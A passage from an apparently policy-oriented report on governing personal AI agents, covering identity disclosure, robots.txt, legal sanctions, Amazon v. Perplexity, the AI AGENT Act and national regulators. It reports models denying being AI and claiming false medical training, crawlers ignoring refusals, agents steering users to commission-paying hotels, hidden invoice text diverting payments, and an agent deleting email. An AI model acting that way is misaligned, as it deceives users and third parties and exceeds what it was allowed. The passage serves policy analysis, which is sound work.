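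A personal agent that answers messages in its user's name is in a similar position to the model playing Jane. Its user may have told it to write as she does, without intending to deceive anyone. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) found that even a job title could make models less likely to acknowledge being AI. When asked about their knowledge, sixteen models acknowledged it in more than 99 per cent of answers when they had no human role, but in 36 per cent when the instructions made them a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, musician or business owner. Some falsely claimed to have had medical training.

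Diep asked the model how it had acquired its expertise, not directly whether it was an AI, so an answer that didn't disclose this wasn't always a lie. Adding one sentence that told the model playing a neurosurgeon to answer honestly if asked about its true nature raised disclosure from 23 to 67 per cent, while telling it to prioritise honesty in general raised disclosure only to 26 per cent.

Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, but they still suggest that whoever writes an agent's standing instructions largely decides whether it follows the norm. A provider could write the sentence into every copy of its agent. On a self-hosted agent, the user would have to add it, and users with something to hide are the most likely to leave it out. Technical credentials could settle the matter without anyone having to ask, but few services check them yet.

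### Taking no for an answer

Since 1994, website owners have been able to publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. The file doesn't block anyone, so respecting these refusals is a norm. Search engine companies obey it because website owners expect them to, and perhaps because they want to remain welcome on those sites.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites research finding that the major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt. But in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues found that bots complied less as the rules became stricter. They published three increasingly strict versions of the file on a busy university website, for two weeks each, and tracked 130 bots that identified themselves. The crawlers that gather pages for AI search rarely checked the file. Some of the bots that appeared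 to break the rules were impostors using a reputable bot's name.

More recent figures come from TollBit, a company that monitors bots and helps publishers charge AI firms for content, so it has an interest in showing that the file is not enough. In 30 per cent of the AI bot page visits it recorded in the last quarter of 2025, the bot ignored an explicit refusal, according to Digiday. For the first half of 2026, PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports roughly 15 per cent. The later figure covers only Europe and only bots that fetch particular pages, not those that collect training data, so the difference doesn't show that behaviour improved by half.

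Those page fetchers are the closest thing in the data to personal agents, and it is unclear whether the norm applies to them. Website owners adopted robots.txt to control programs that copy whole sites. If a user asks her agent to read one hotel's cancellation policy, the visit looks more like her own browser opening the page. Google takes this view in its documentation, where it says its fetchers generally ignore robots.txt when a user has requested the page. But a website owner may see the agent as just another machine that reads the page without looking at the advertisements.

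A norm depends on people agreeing about what counts as a breach, and they don't agree on when an agent breaches robots.txt. Newer versions of the file may help a little. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes an extra line, introduced by Cloudflare, in which a site states its preferences on search, AI input and AI training. None of these preferences covers an agent that tries to book a room or cancel a stranger's gym class.

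### Professions with a licence to lose

Lawyers have much clearer rules. In July 2024 the American Bar Association, whose model rules of conduct most states have adapted, published Formal Opinion 512, which applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. A lawyer must understand a tool's limits well enough to use it competently, and must check its work as closely as the tool and the task require. The lawyer also needs the client's informed consent before giving confidential information to a system that learns from what people enter, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter isn't enough. Supervising lawyers must set policies for their staff's use of AI, much as they already answer for the work of human assistants.

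The opinion is advisory and barely addresses agents that act on their own, but its reasoning easily extends to them. A lawyer who connects an agent to her inbox gives it access to her clients' letters, and she remains responsible for any document it files under her signature.

Courts have enforced that last point. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers in a lawsuit against Walmart after their side filed a motion citing eight cases that didn't exist. One of the lawyers had used an AI tool to find the cases. The judge fined him $3,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case. The other two hadn't used AI, but the judge fined them $1,000 each because their signatures were on a motion they hadn't read. No equivalent rule requires ordinary users to read what goes out in their name.

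A $3,000 fine may not deter a lawyer from skipping the citation check on an AI-drafted filing. Suppose the check takes three hours, worth $900, and a lawyer who skips it has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. The fine then costs her $300 on average, so skipping the check still saves her money. If she instead risks a suspension that would cost her $100,000 in income, the average cost is $10,000, and she will do the check. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama, ruling on three lawyers whose filings contained invented citations, reasoned that fines and public embarrassment had not deterred others. The judge removed the three from the case and referred them to the state bar, which can take away a licence.

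Licensing also helps because the regulator has a list of everyone who holds a licence, so an offender can't return under a new name. The rules make one person responsible for each piece of work, and in court an opponent has an incentive to look for mistakes in it. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* contrasts Shambaugh's situation with that of actuaries, who qualify through years of exams. It predicts that the profession would soon identify and discipline anyone whose agents wrote its articles or sat its exams.

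Even so, the threat doesn't make everyone careful. By the end of 2025, researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed hundreds of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. Many involved people representing themselves, who had no licence to lose, but plenty involved lawyers.

Software engineers also have codes of conduct. The one from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, tells members to avoid harm and respect privacy. The ACM can expel a member who breaks the code, but people don't need to be members to write software. American licensing boards introduced an exam for professional software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Employers can still dismiss a careless engineer, and a project's maintainers can block an account, but someone like the owner of MJ Rathbun can replace a blocked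 account in a few minutes with a new email address.

A professional duty also covers only professional work. A lawyer must read every line her agent files in court, but she has no such duty when the same agent complains to a hotel for her.

### Written codes and default settings

Some people have tried to write general rules for agents. The anonymous *Agent Constitution* makes whoever delegates authority responsible for what the agent does, and forbids the agent to act outside that person's domain. *Consent-Based Authority* (2026), also anonymous, asks agents to be cautious about instructions they can't trace to the consent of the people affected. The gym customer's agent would have done less harm under either set of rules.

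On Bicchieri's account, though, publishing a rule isn't enough to create a norm. People also have to expect others to follow it, and these codes give them no reason to expect that. Nesbitt jokes that no AI is known to implement the satirical standard.

Default settings have a better chance, because they can change what people expect without anyone having to be persuaded first. Apple's phones add "Sent from my iPhone" to emails unless the owner removes it, and many people now read the line as an apology for brevity. If Muse and its rivals all added "Sent by my agent", the default would turn into a norm. Recipients would soon notice when the line was missing, and a user who removed it might have to explain why.

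A bad default could become a norm just as easily. If most agents wrote in their users' names without disclosing it, people would stop expecting disclosure, and the first provider to add it would make its customers look rude. Whoever sets the defaults early therefore has considerable influence. Chaffer and colleagues want to use that influence deliberately, by building mandates, limits and records into the protocols that carry agents' messages, so that they still apply when an agent moves between services.

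Few social or professional norms for using agents exist yet. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) compared OpenClaw and the services around it with a list of 64 functions that a stable society is supposed to need, drawn from the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons. At most 19 per cent were present, nearly all of them technical, and Ruan found no shared values behind them. The exact score depends heavily on a 1950s theory of human societies, but the general finding is believable. Programmers have built ways for agents to find, message and pay each other much faster than people have agreed on how agents should behave.

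### Conventions among agents

Agents might also develop conventions without anyone writing them down. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested this in a 2025 experiment with groups of language models. In each round, two agents from the group chose names from a list. They gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last few rounds and didn't know it belonged to a group.

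The groups nevertheless settled on a single name, usually within about 15 rounds. They also favoured certain names even when agents tested alone showed no preference, so testing one agent at a time would not have predicted the result. When the researchers added agents that always used a different name, a large enough minority could make the whole group switch. The size of the minority needed varied widely between models.

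Ruan cites a study that reported norms forming on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The site had more than 770,000 registered accounts, of which about 12 per cent were active. The study's evidence is hard to interpret because many of the "agents" may have been people. Shambaugh mentions an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook.

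In the naming game, every agent did best by matching its partner, so the agents settled on a convention, like driving on the right, without giving anything up. But an agent that declines to cancel a stranger's place on a waiting list leaves its own user further down the list, and the experiment gives no reason to expect a group of agents to adopt that kind of restraint by themselves.

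## Whether platforms must admit users' agents

A website that doesn't want agents can block them, ban them in its terms of service, or sue the company that makes them. Amazon has tried all three against the shopping assistant in Perplexity's browser, Comet. The dispute is about whether a person with an Amazon account may have software shop for her. The broader question is whether a user may do through an agent whatever she may do herself. A law that allowed this would give her a right of delegation.

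Premise 2 depends partly on whether platforms must admit users' agents. If a user can shop on Amazon only with Amazon's own agent, she can't switch to a more loyal one. Premise 5 is a reason for caution about a strong right of delegation, because such a right would weaken exclusion, one of the few penalties that outsiders can impose on a badly behaved agent.

### What users and platforms stand to lose

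Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue for the right by comparing it with ordinary delegation. A relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient exercises the patient's authority and needs no separate authority. A user's agent likewise exercises an entitlement she already has. They regard the agent as another kind of browser, and a website shouldn't make her use a particular browser. They also expect agents to give ordinary people some of the help that the rich get from lawyers and personal assistants, such as challenging an unfair charge. If platforms can shut out independent agents, they can push customers towards the platforms' own agents.

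One objection is that businesses often refuse to let customers delegate to other people. A gym member, for example, can't lend her card to a friend. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend would get something he might otherwise have paid for, whereas software is not a potential customer. But the firm behind the software can also get something it might otherwise have paid for. Meta wants a commission on what Muse buys, and it would gain a good deal by standing between Amazon and its customers.

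Platforms worry about security and fraud. An agent that has read a dishonest review may order something its user didn't want, and the shop then has to deal with the complaint. A platform may also mistake an agent that doesn't identify itself for a thief.

Platforms also worry about cost. They told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. If one visitor in twenty used such an agent and the rest browsed as before, total traffic would nearly double. This is a good reason to limit or charge the heaviest users, but not to exclude an agent that loads ten pages. Most of the extra load now comes from programs that collect training data, and Pattison and colleagues would still let websites ban those programs.

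Another objection is that platforms lose advertising revenue because agents may not load advertisements. Pattison and colleagues answer that people may already use ad blockers, so the lost revenue doesn't justify a ban. But many websites turn away visitors who use ad blockers, and a right to avoid advertisements doesn't oblige a website to provide the page without them. The objection is weakest for a shop, which still earns something when an agent buys headphones. A newspaper may earn nothing from an agent that reads an article and summarizes it for its user. Pattison and colleagues suggest that agents could make small payments for what they read, but few publishers could support themselves on such payments yet.

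### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not have permission to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, and California's equivalent.

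On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in the judge's view, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if Amazon's customers had consented. If that were right, a user's consent alone would never be enough to let an agent into their account.

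A federal appeals court paused the order eight days later. Perplexity told the court that Amazon was trying to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon's position was a little awkward because its own "Buy for Me" feature sends an agent to other companies' shops.

The Ninth Circuit set the order aside on 4 August in *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026). It was the first federal appeals court to apply the hacking law to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). It held that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers, because the user had accessed them with the help of Perplexity's tool. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the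 terms" on which agents enter, as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reported. The court refused on 10 September, according to the trade site Everything-PR, and the case went back to the district judge.

The ruling interprets one word in a hacking law and doesn't create a right of delegation. Retail Insight Network reports that the judges confined it to the facts before them and left other kinds of liability open. Amazon still doesn't have to let Comet in. It can try to detect the assistant, and it can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms. The ruling also may not protect Muse. Comet's assistant works in the user's own browser, but Muse works from a computer in Meta's cloud and carries on after the user closes the app, so a court might more readily find that Meta, rather than the user, had accessed the site.

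Platforms have other legal means of keeping agents out, as Pattison and colleagues explain. In 2000 a court stopped a price-comparison service whose software generated about 1.5 per cent of eBay's daily traffic, treating it as a trespass on eBay's computers. But three years later California's highest court rejected a similar claim by Intel over mass emails, because they had not damaged or impaired its servers. Antitrust law is unlikely to help users, since a company generally has no duty to help its competitors. The FTC might act against a platform that advertised unrestricted access while secretly blocking agents, but the platform could satisfy the FTC by disclosing the blocking.

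Even if the user is the one who accesses Amazon, the agent's operator may still be liable for what happens there, because access and liability are separate legal questions. A carmaker, for example, can be liable for a brake failure when someone else was driving. The Software & Information Industry Association, which supported Amazon's request for a rehearing, complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is liable for what its agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

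### Three principles in three businesses

Pattison and colleagues want three principles to govern access:

- **Delegation.** If a user is entitled to use a service, there should be a strong presumption that her authenticated agent may use it for her.
- **Transparency.** Platforms should disclose how they treat agents and why they block any. Agents should identify themselves and the people who authorised them.
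- **Proportional restriction.** A platform may restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk, only if no milder measure would work, and only if the benefits justify the costs.

Evidence of a concrete risk could come from past incidents or safety tests, but not from speculation. Fraud, server load and other people's privacy are acceptable reasons for a restriction, but protecting the platform's own agent from competition is not.

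A bank's customer may check her balance and pay her bills, so by default her agent may too. Under the transparency principle, the bank could ask the agent for a signed grant. Hidden text in an invoice can cause an agent to send a payment to a fraudster, but a ban on all agents would probably fail the proportionality test. The bank could instead let agents read statements, cap their payments at $200 a day, and ask the customer to approve any new payee. Britain and the EU already require banks to let authorised firms read accounts and start payments with the customer's consent. The bank's best reason to refuse agents is that it may have to refund a payment after an agent's mistake, though it had no say in how the agent works. The law can remove much of that reason by making the agent's provider share the loss.

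Suppose 50,000 fans want 10,000 concert tickets, which go on sale at ten o'clock with a limit of two each. A fan's agent may buy two on the fan's behalf, but it can complete the form in half a second, so fans who type it themselves may get nothing. The delegation principle applies to agents that keep to their users' limits, and it is unclear whether typing speed counts as one of those limits. Transparency does help here, because the seller needs to know whom each agent represents. Otherwise a tout could send 500 of them. For pages that anyone may read anonymously, Pattison and colleagues would let an agent prove that somebody had authorised it without naming that person, but this wouldn't be enough for ticket sales. The seller could also avoid the race by taking entries all day and drawing names at random. Fans without agents would then have the same chance as everyone else, and the seller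 wouldn't need to ban agents.

The delegation principle works least well on a dating site. A member may write to other members, so on a literal reading her agent may too. But the other members joined to meet people, and someone who had spent a week exchanging jokes with her agent would feel cheated. Her entitlement to write to them is personal, and she can't pass it to someone else. Transparency as Pattison and colleagues define it doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would identify itself to the site but not necessarily to the person reading the message. They accept that some places, such as support groups, may exclude agents, but they treat these as exceptions that need a concrete justification. A dating site could easily justify keeping agents out of its conversations, but it would have more trouble justifying a ban on an agent that only found an evening when two members were both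 free.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would give users a right of delegation on the largest platforms. According to the official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), Warner introduced it alone on 21 July as S. 5051, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The introduced bill has the same full title and length as the June draft and cites the same statutes, so the changes were probably small. It was still in committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it later that month. If it hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Warner will have to reintroduce it.

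The June text, which Senator Mark Warner's office published as the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), applies to online services with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. It covers personal finance as well as shopping and social media, so the biggest banks would probably qualify. Neither a New York hotel's own website nor an Australian gym would. A user of a covered platform could appoint one or more "custodial user agents" to shop, manage her posts and change her settings "on the same terms as a user".

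The platform would have to maintain an interface for these agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If it had its own agent, as Amazon does, it would have to give competing agents equivalent access. It could limit traffic and charge agents that exceeded the limits, in proportion to the cost and risk they caused. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Senator Mark Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks one price thousands of times an hour. The platform could not redesign its interface to unreasonably exclude agents.

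In return, agents would owe duties to their users. Besides the ban on self-dealing, they would have to act with the care of a prudent person and record their actions in real time. They could not use a user's data for advertising or pass her authority to another company's agent without her permission. No contract or consent form could waive these duties. Genasci Smith and colleagues would let a user agree to other uses of her data, but the draft is stricter, which seems wise given how readily people approve things. Providers could still charge users, and Warner's office thinks affiliate links might be acceptable if the agent doesn't put them ahead of the user's interests. Meta would surely argue that its planned commission meets that condition.

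Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents used the interface. The FTC could let them start by attesting that they met its terms, and the FTC or an approved certification body would evaluate each registration within 180 days. A certified provider would be presumed compliant until someone proved otherwise. No certifier could get most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. That rule alone might not prevent another TRUSTe, since a certifier could still depend on fees from many providers.

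The FTC could remove a provider from the register if the provider or its agents violated the duties. In setting fines, it would count each affected user as a separate violation, so the total could be large even when disloyalty costs each user only $60. But the draft gives users no right to sue, so they would depend on the FTC to act.

A platform could refuse an agent whose provider hadn't registered, one that repeatedly facilitated fraud, or one whose user had withdrawn consent. It could also refuse an agent that failed the platform's published security and privacy standards, but it would then have to explain the refusal to the provider and the FTC and give the provider 14 days to fix the problem. The provider could appeal to the FTC.

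### Self-hosted agents and the other way in

The draft counts a user who runs an agent for herself as its provider. An OpenClaw user would have to register before her agent could use Amazon's interface, and she would owe herself the duties of a careful provider. This sounds odd, but registration might require only a short online form and would produce at least a partial list of self-hosted agents, which nobody has now.

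She might not bother to use a separate channel for agents. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill assumes agents will use one and doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser as if it were her. Comet's assistant works in her browser, and OpenClaw can too. The Ninth Circuit's ruling makes this route somewhat safer for providers, because a company that stays in the browser avoids both registration and the duties that come with it. The platform may still block the agent, but it has to detect it first. If the separate channel is slow or expensive, the companies most willing to exploit their users will have the strongest reason to avoid it.

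### Auditors, commissioners and unpaid losses

Goodman doubts that anyone can yet verify what the draft requires. An adequate record would show why an agent acted as it did, which current logs can't reliably do, and harm that arises among several agents can be hard to trace to one of them. But the draft requires only a record of actions, and auditors could test an agent's loyalty by randomly varying commissions instead of relying on its explanations. Goodman accepts that a law can come before the technology if the government has the capacity to advance auditing.

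Goodman's concern about the FTC is harder to answer. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, which leaves the FTC more exposed to political pressure. Under the bill, a deregistered provider would lose its guaranteed access to every covered platform at once. A president who disliked a company's owner, or the political content of its model's answers, could press the FTC to deregister it. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the FTC to prove a violation in court before deregistering a provider, but a dangerous agent would then keep its access for longer unless a judge could suspend it in the meantime.

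The bill also leaves unpaid losses to existing law, including when an agent's mistake binds its user. The draft would set up a working group of agencies to propose ways to prevent fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake" from harming businesses and the government. The group's task would not cover harm to users, or to bystanders such as the person on the gym's waiting list.

A right of access makes this gap more important. A shop that can refuse agents can avoid their mistakes, but a covered platform would lose that option. Suppose one agent order in 1,000 is a mistake, and each mistake costs the shop $20 in postage and handling. A charge of two cents an order would cover this. But the draft allows charges only for agents that exceed the platform's usage limits, so the shop would have to absorb the cost of other agents' mistakes or raise prices for everyone. Making registered providers pay for such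 errors would be fairer.

### Telephones and gatekeepers

American regulators faced a similar dispute over telephones. AT&T, which then ran most of the country's telephone system, forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment because it might harm the network. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in favour of the Carterfone, a device that connected two-way radios to telephone lines, and allowed customers to attach equipment that did not harm the network. Goodman credits rulings like this one with enabling competition and encouraging innovation that eventually included the internet.

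Competition was slow to follow the ruling. The telephone companies began requiring customers to rent a protective device before connecting other companies' equipment, which made competing products more expensive. In the mid-1970s the FCC replaced this requirement with a registration scheme that let customers plug in equipment directly if it met technical standards. Warner's bill would start with registration and forbid platforms to obstruct agents in similar ways. But an agent is harder to certify than a telephone, because its provider can change it overnight after it passes a test.

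The EU's Digital Markets Act places duties on very large platforms, known as gatekeepers. Its usual threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU is close to Warner's 50 million. Users can authorise another company to fetch their data from a gatekeeper continuously, and gatekeepers must make some of their systems work with competitors' products, but the act doesn't give users a general right to have an agent shop for them.

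Goodman notes that even these narrower duties have been difficult to enforce against Meta and Apple. In March 2025 the European Commission specified how Apple must open several iPhone features to other companies' devices. Apple challenged the decision in court and delayed some new features for European customers. Amazon could similarly dispute the details of its interface for agents. Warner's draft lets a provider appeal against a refusal on security grounds but sets no deadline for the FTC's decision, so a small company might run out of money while waiting.

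## Public rules for offering agents

A right of access to Amazon matters only after someone has released an agent. Governments can also set rules for releasing agents, and premise 5 depends partly on whether those rules can bind a careless provider or a user who wants a dishonest agent.

Suppose an agent keeps booking a $290 hotel over an equally good one at $270 because the more expensive hotel pays the agent's provider a commission. A regulator could fine the provider afterwards under ordinary consumer law. Before launch, it could have required the provider to test the agent for this kind of steering, or barred unregistered firms from offering agents. It could also require providers to report such failures, so that the regulator learns of them before millions of people have overpaid. Each approach requires the regulator to obtain certain information and to be able to enforce its rules against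 someone.

| Instrument | What the regulator must see | Whom it must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law, applied after harm | The harm and its cause | Someone who can pay or obey an order |
| Duties before launch | The design, default settings, terms and test results | The provider, while it can still change the product |
| Registration or licensing | Who is offering agents, on or off the register | Unregistered providers, or the banks and platforms that deal with them |
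| Incident reporting | Failures, and how many people use each agent | Whoever notices a failure, usually the provider or the user |

### Muse and the British regulators

Britain has no statute on personal agents, so it relies on existing laws. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises payments and other financial services, the Information Commission (ICO) enforces data protection, and Ofcom covers communications and online safety. They work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). One hotel booking can involve several of them, since the agent may read a calendar, recommend a room and pay for it. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* warns that agents trigger several sets of obligations at once and expose gaps between regulators organised by sector.

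On 30 October 2026, the four regulators published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF (2026)), on how existing law applies to personal agents and how the regulators would cooperate as more people used agents. On 16 November they wrote to the Chancellor and other ministers, setting out what they expected of firms bringing agents to market (DRCF (2026)). They also complained that, although some firms had come forward early, "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators", as quoted by Tom Loosemore, a former deputy director of the UK's Government Digital Service, in *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore (2026)).

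That complaint points to the main weakness of the British approach, which is that consumer law doesn't require firms to show their agents to the CMA before launch. Regulators therefore see a new product in time to change it only if the firm cooperates.

Meta did cooperate, at least with the CMA. According to the statement that the CMA (2026) issued when Muse launched in Britain on 24 November, Meta had told it of the plan several weeks earlier, and after their discussions Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer. The CMA did not list the changes in its statement, so it is hard to judge how much the discussions achieved. But it did explain what it expects of any firm that supplies a personal agent:

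- The agent has to work the way the marketing claims.
- The firm must explain the risks and limitations when someone signs up, and later explain what giving the agent more access or autonomy would mean.
- The user must be able to control the agent easily and know what each choice will do.
- The terms must be fair and contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

The FCA set out its own expectations the same day in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It addressed them to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, so they are relevant to Meta even though it is not a bank. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits and gave examples of good and poor practice.

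The CMA had already published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) in March. This guidance is mainly for businesses whose agents deal with customers, such as a hotel that uses one to handle refunds. The business is responsible for the agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. It should train the agent to respect customers' rights, have people check its work regularly, and fix problems quickly. It should also tell customers they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions.

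In one of the CMA's examples, which comes close to a personal agent, a deal-comparison service uses an agent to ask customers their preferences and find the cheapest match. The service must disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. By that standard, a provider that took a commission on the $290 room would at least have to disclose it. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a CMA research paper, goes further and concludes that it is probably illegal for an agent to steer people in ways that harm their economic interests.

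The penalties are large enough to worry a big firm. The CMA can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and since April 2025 it has been able to do so without going to court. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so the maximum fine would be around $20 billion. But the CMA may not find out about the breach. The regulators have set up a form for people to describe their experiences with agents, but someone who doesn't know they overpaid $20 a night for a hotel has nothing to report. The CMA would have to ask Meta for its booking records or test the agent itself.

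In some of its advice, the CMA also expects a lot of users. It encourages them to check their settings when they sign up and regularly afterwards, and to consider starting with the most limited mode. In Yan's experiment, such settings protected people less well than answering every prompt. The CMA's demand that suppliers put customers' interests "at the heart of design" might protect users better. If that means safe default settings, it would help people who never open the settings menu. No court has decided whether it does, and *AI shopping agents*, by the law firm CMS, describes the application of British consumer law to these agents as uncertain and untested.

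### What British law has not settled

The most urgent gap is in the rules for payments. In March the FCA announced that it would consider whether agents needed new payment rules. Payment Expert (2026) called this a notable step, since the FCA had usually preferred to apply existing rules to new technology. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggests splitting the question of consent in two. A court or bank would first ask what the user authorised, such as a budget of £100, and then whether each payment stayed within it. If a payment did not, the firm that deployed the agent might bear some responsibility. This would settle a case in which the agent spends £140, but it would not help a user whose agent spends £95 at a fake shop, because that payment is within the budget.

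Pinsent Masons also thinks a new regulated category could emerge for payment firms that handle payments started by agents. That would amount to licensing, but it would cover only payments and not other things an agent might do, such as deleting someone's email.

People who buy through an agent may also lose a well-known credit card protection. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, if a British user pays £600 by credit card for a hotel that closes before she arrives, she can claim the money from the card company. The rule depends on a direct link between the customer, the lender and the seller. The consumer group Which? warns that a bank may argue that a shopping agent breaks this link, just as some unconnected payment processors already break it. The bank's argument seems stronger if the agent's provider takes her money and pays the hotel itself than if the agent only types her card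 number into the hotel's website, and few users will know which happened.

British law does not define an agent's identity either. A recent review, summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, calls for users to be able to grant agents authority that has clear limits and that others can verify. It warns that the standards now coming from the market may not work together. The ICO is preparing guidance and a statutory code, and in October it opened a six-week call for evidence on agents. It has also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about recent tests in which agents reportedly got past protections. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) stresses that these are enquiries and that nobody has been found in breach. The ICO's Richard Nevinson said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", a remark also reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan,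 2026).

Ministers have been slower than the regulators. Loosemore knows of no senior official who has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. Someone could lose their income if an agent mishandled their benefits claim, and a refund policy designed for shopping would help little. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), sent to the prime minister on 1 December, criticises the government for missing a November deadline to answer a parliamentary report on AI and human rights. One of that report's three main principles was the right to an effective remedy.

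### Singapore, China and the European Union

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework mostly addresses organisations that deploy agents. It recommends that they decide in advance what an agent may access and do, name the people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and teach users about its limits. In the hotel example, this would mean giving the agent access to the calendar but not the whole inbox, and requiring approval before payment. The framework covers agent design much more directly than Britain's consumer law does. But it is voluntary, so it mainly helps firms that already want to be careful.

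China used a blunter method. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Some employers told staff who had already installed it to report this for a security check. The state could reach users through their employers, so it did not need to find OpenClaw's provider. This protects the banks' records but does not cover agents that employees run at home. Officials did not oppose the software in general, and at about the same time the Longgang district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies for companies that built on OpenClaw.

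China also has a registration scheme. Under rules from 2023, firms that offer the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The scheme gives officials a list of providers and a way to keep others off the market. It doesn't cover people who develop or use such software without offering it to the public, so a private agent doesn't have to be registered.

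The EU's AI Act sets more detailed duties, but which ones apply depends largely on what a system is for. It lists recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk uses, but not booking hotels, and a personal agent can do all three. If a shopkeeper asks her agent to rank twenty job applicants, a system that its provider offered for errands is doing high-risk work. The provider can point out that its terms exclude recruitment. The act treats someone who changes a system's purpose in this way as its provider, so the shopkeeper could have to carry out testing and documentation that she has no means of doing. *Ahead of the Curve*, a 2025 report by the research group The Future Society, accepts that the act covers agents but notes that its drafters did not have them in mind.

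EU consumer law assumes that a human makes the purchase, the law professor Christoph Busch writes in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE). An online shop must get the consumer to acknowledge explicitly that she is agreeing to pay, usually by clicking a clearly labelled button, and it is unclear whether her agent can do this for her. The law also protects consumers from dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people's choices, but gives no equivalent protection to their agents. A hotel risks breaking the law if it falsely tells a person that only one room is left, but the law is less clear if the hotel hides the same lie in text that only agents read.

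Busch proposes building the rules into the protocols that agents use, which he calls "compliance by protocol". A hotel's system could refuse to complete a booking until the agent had received the cancellation terms and presented proof of the user's consent. That would work well for duties that software can check, such as supplying the total price. It would do less to ensure fairness, since a protocol can confirm that the hotel sent its terms but not that they are reasonable.

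### Reporting what goes wrong

Rules on incident reporting would help regulators learn what agents do after launch. Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho make the general case in *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, a 2025 policy brief for Stanford's HAI. The term "adverse event reporting" comes from medicine, where doctors and manufacturers report harm that appears only after a drug goes on sale. Gailmard and her colleagues argue that reports from real use would show officials where the law has gaps, so they could write new rules only there. A government could start with a small system and expand it, without creating a large new agency.

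Incident reporting would suit personal agents in some ways, because providers already keep logs. If one user reports that her agent forgot an instruction and deleted her email, the provider can search the logs for similar failures. Deciding what to report is difficult. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, major damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. Summer Yue's lost emails would probably not qualify, even if a hotel-booking agent counted as high-risk.

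If providers had to report every small failure, though, the regulator would receive more reports than it could handle. An agent that made ten million purchases a year and got one in 1,000 wrong would generate 10,000 reports. It would make more sense for the provider to report each serious case separately and send regular totals for the rest, sorted by cause. The totals would need to come with figures on use so that the regulator could compare complaint rates. An agent with ten million users and 400 complaints would have 40 complaints per million users, while one with 100,000 users and only 20 complaints would have 200 per million.

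Providers have a reason to under-report if each report might become evidence in a lawsuit. A regulator could offer lighter penalties to firms that report promptly, while leaving victims free to sue. It would also need reports from outsiders. The person who lost a place on the Australian gym's waiting list could have complained to the gym but could not have known that an agent was involved, so the gym would have had to notice the pattern and report it.

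### An agent with no provider

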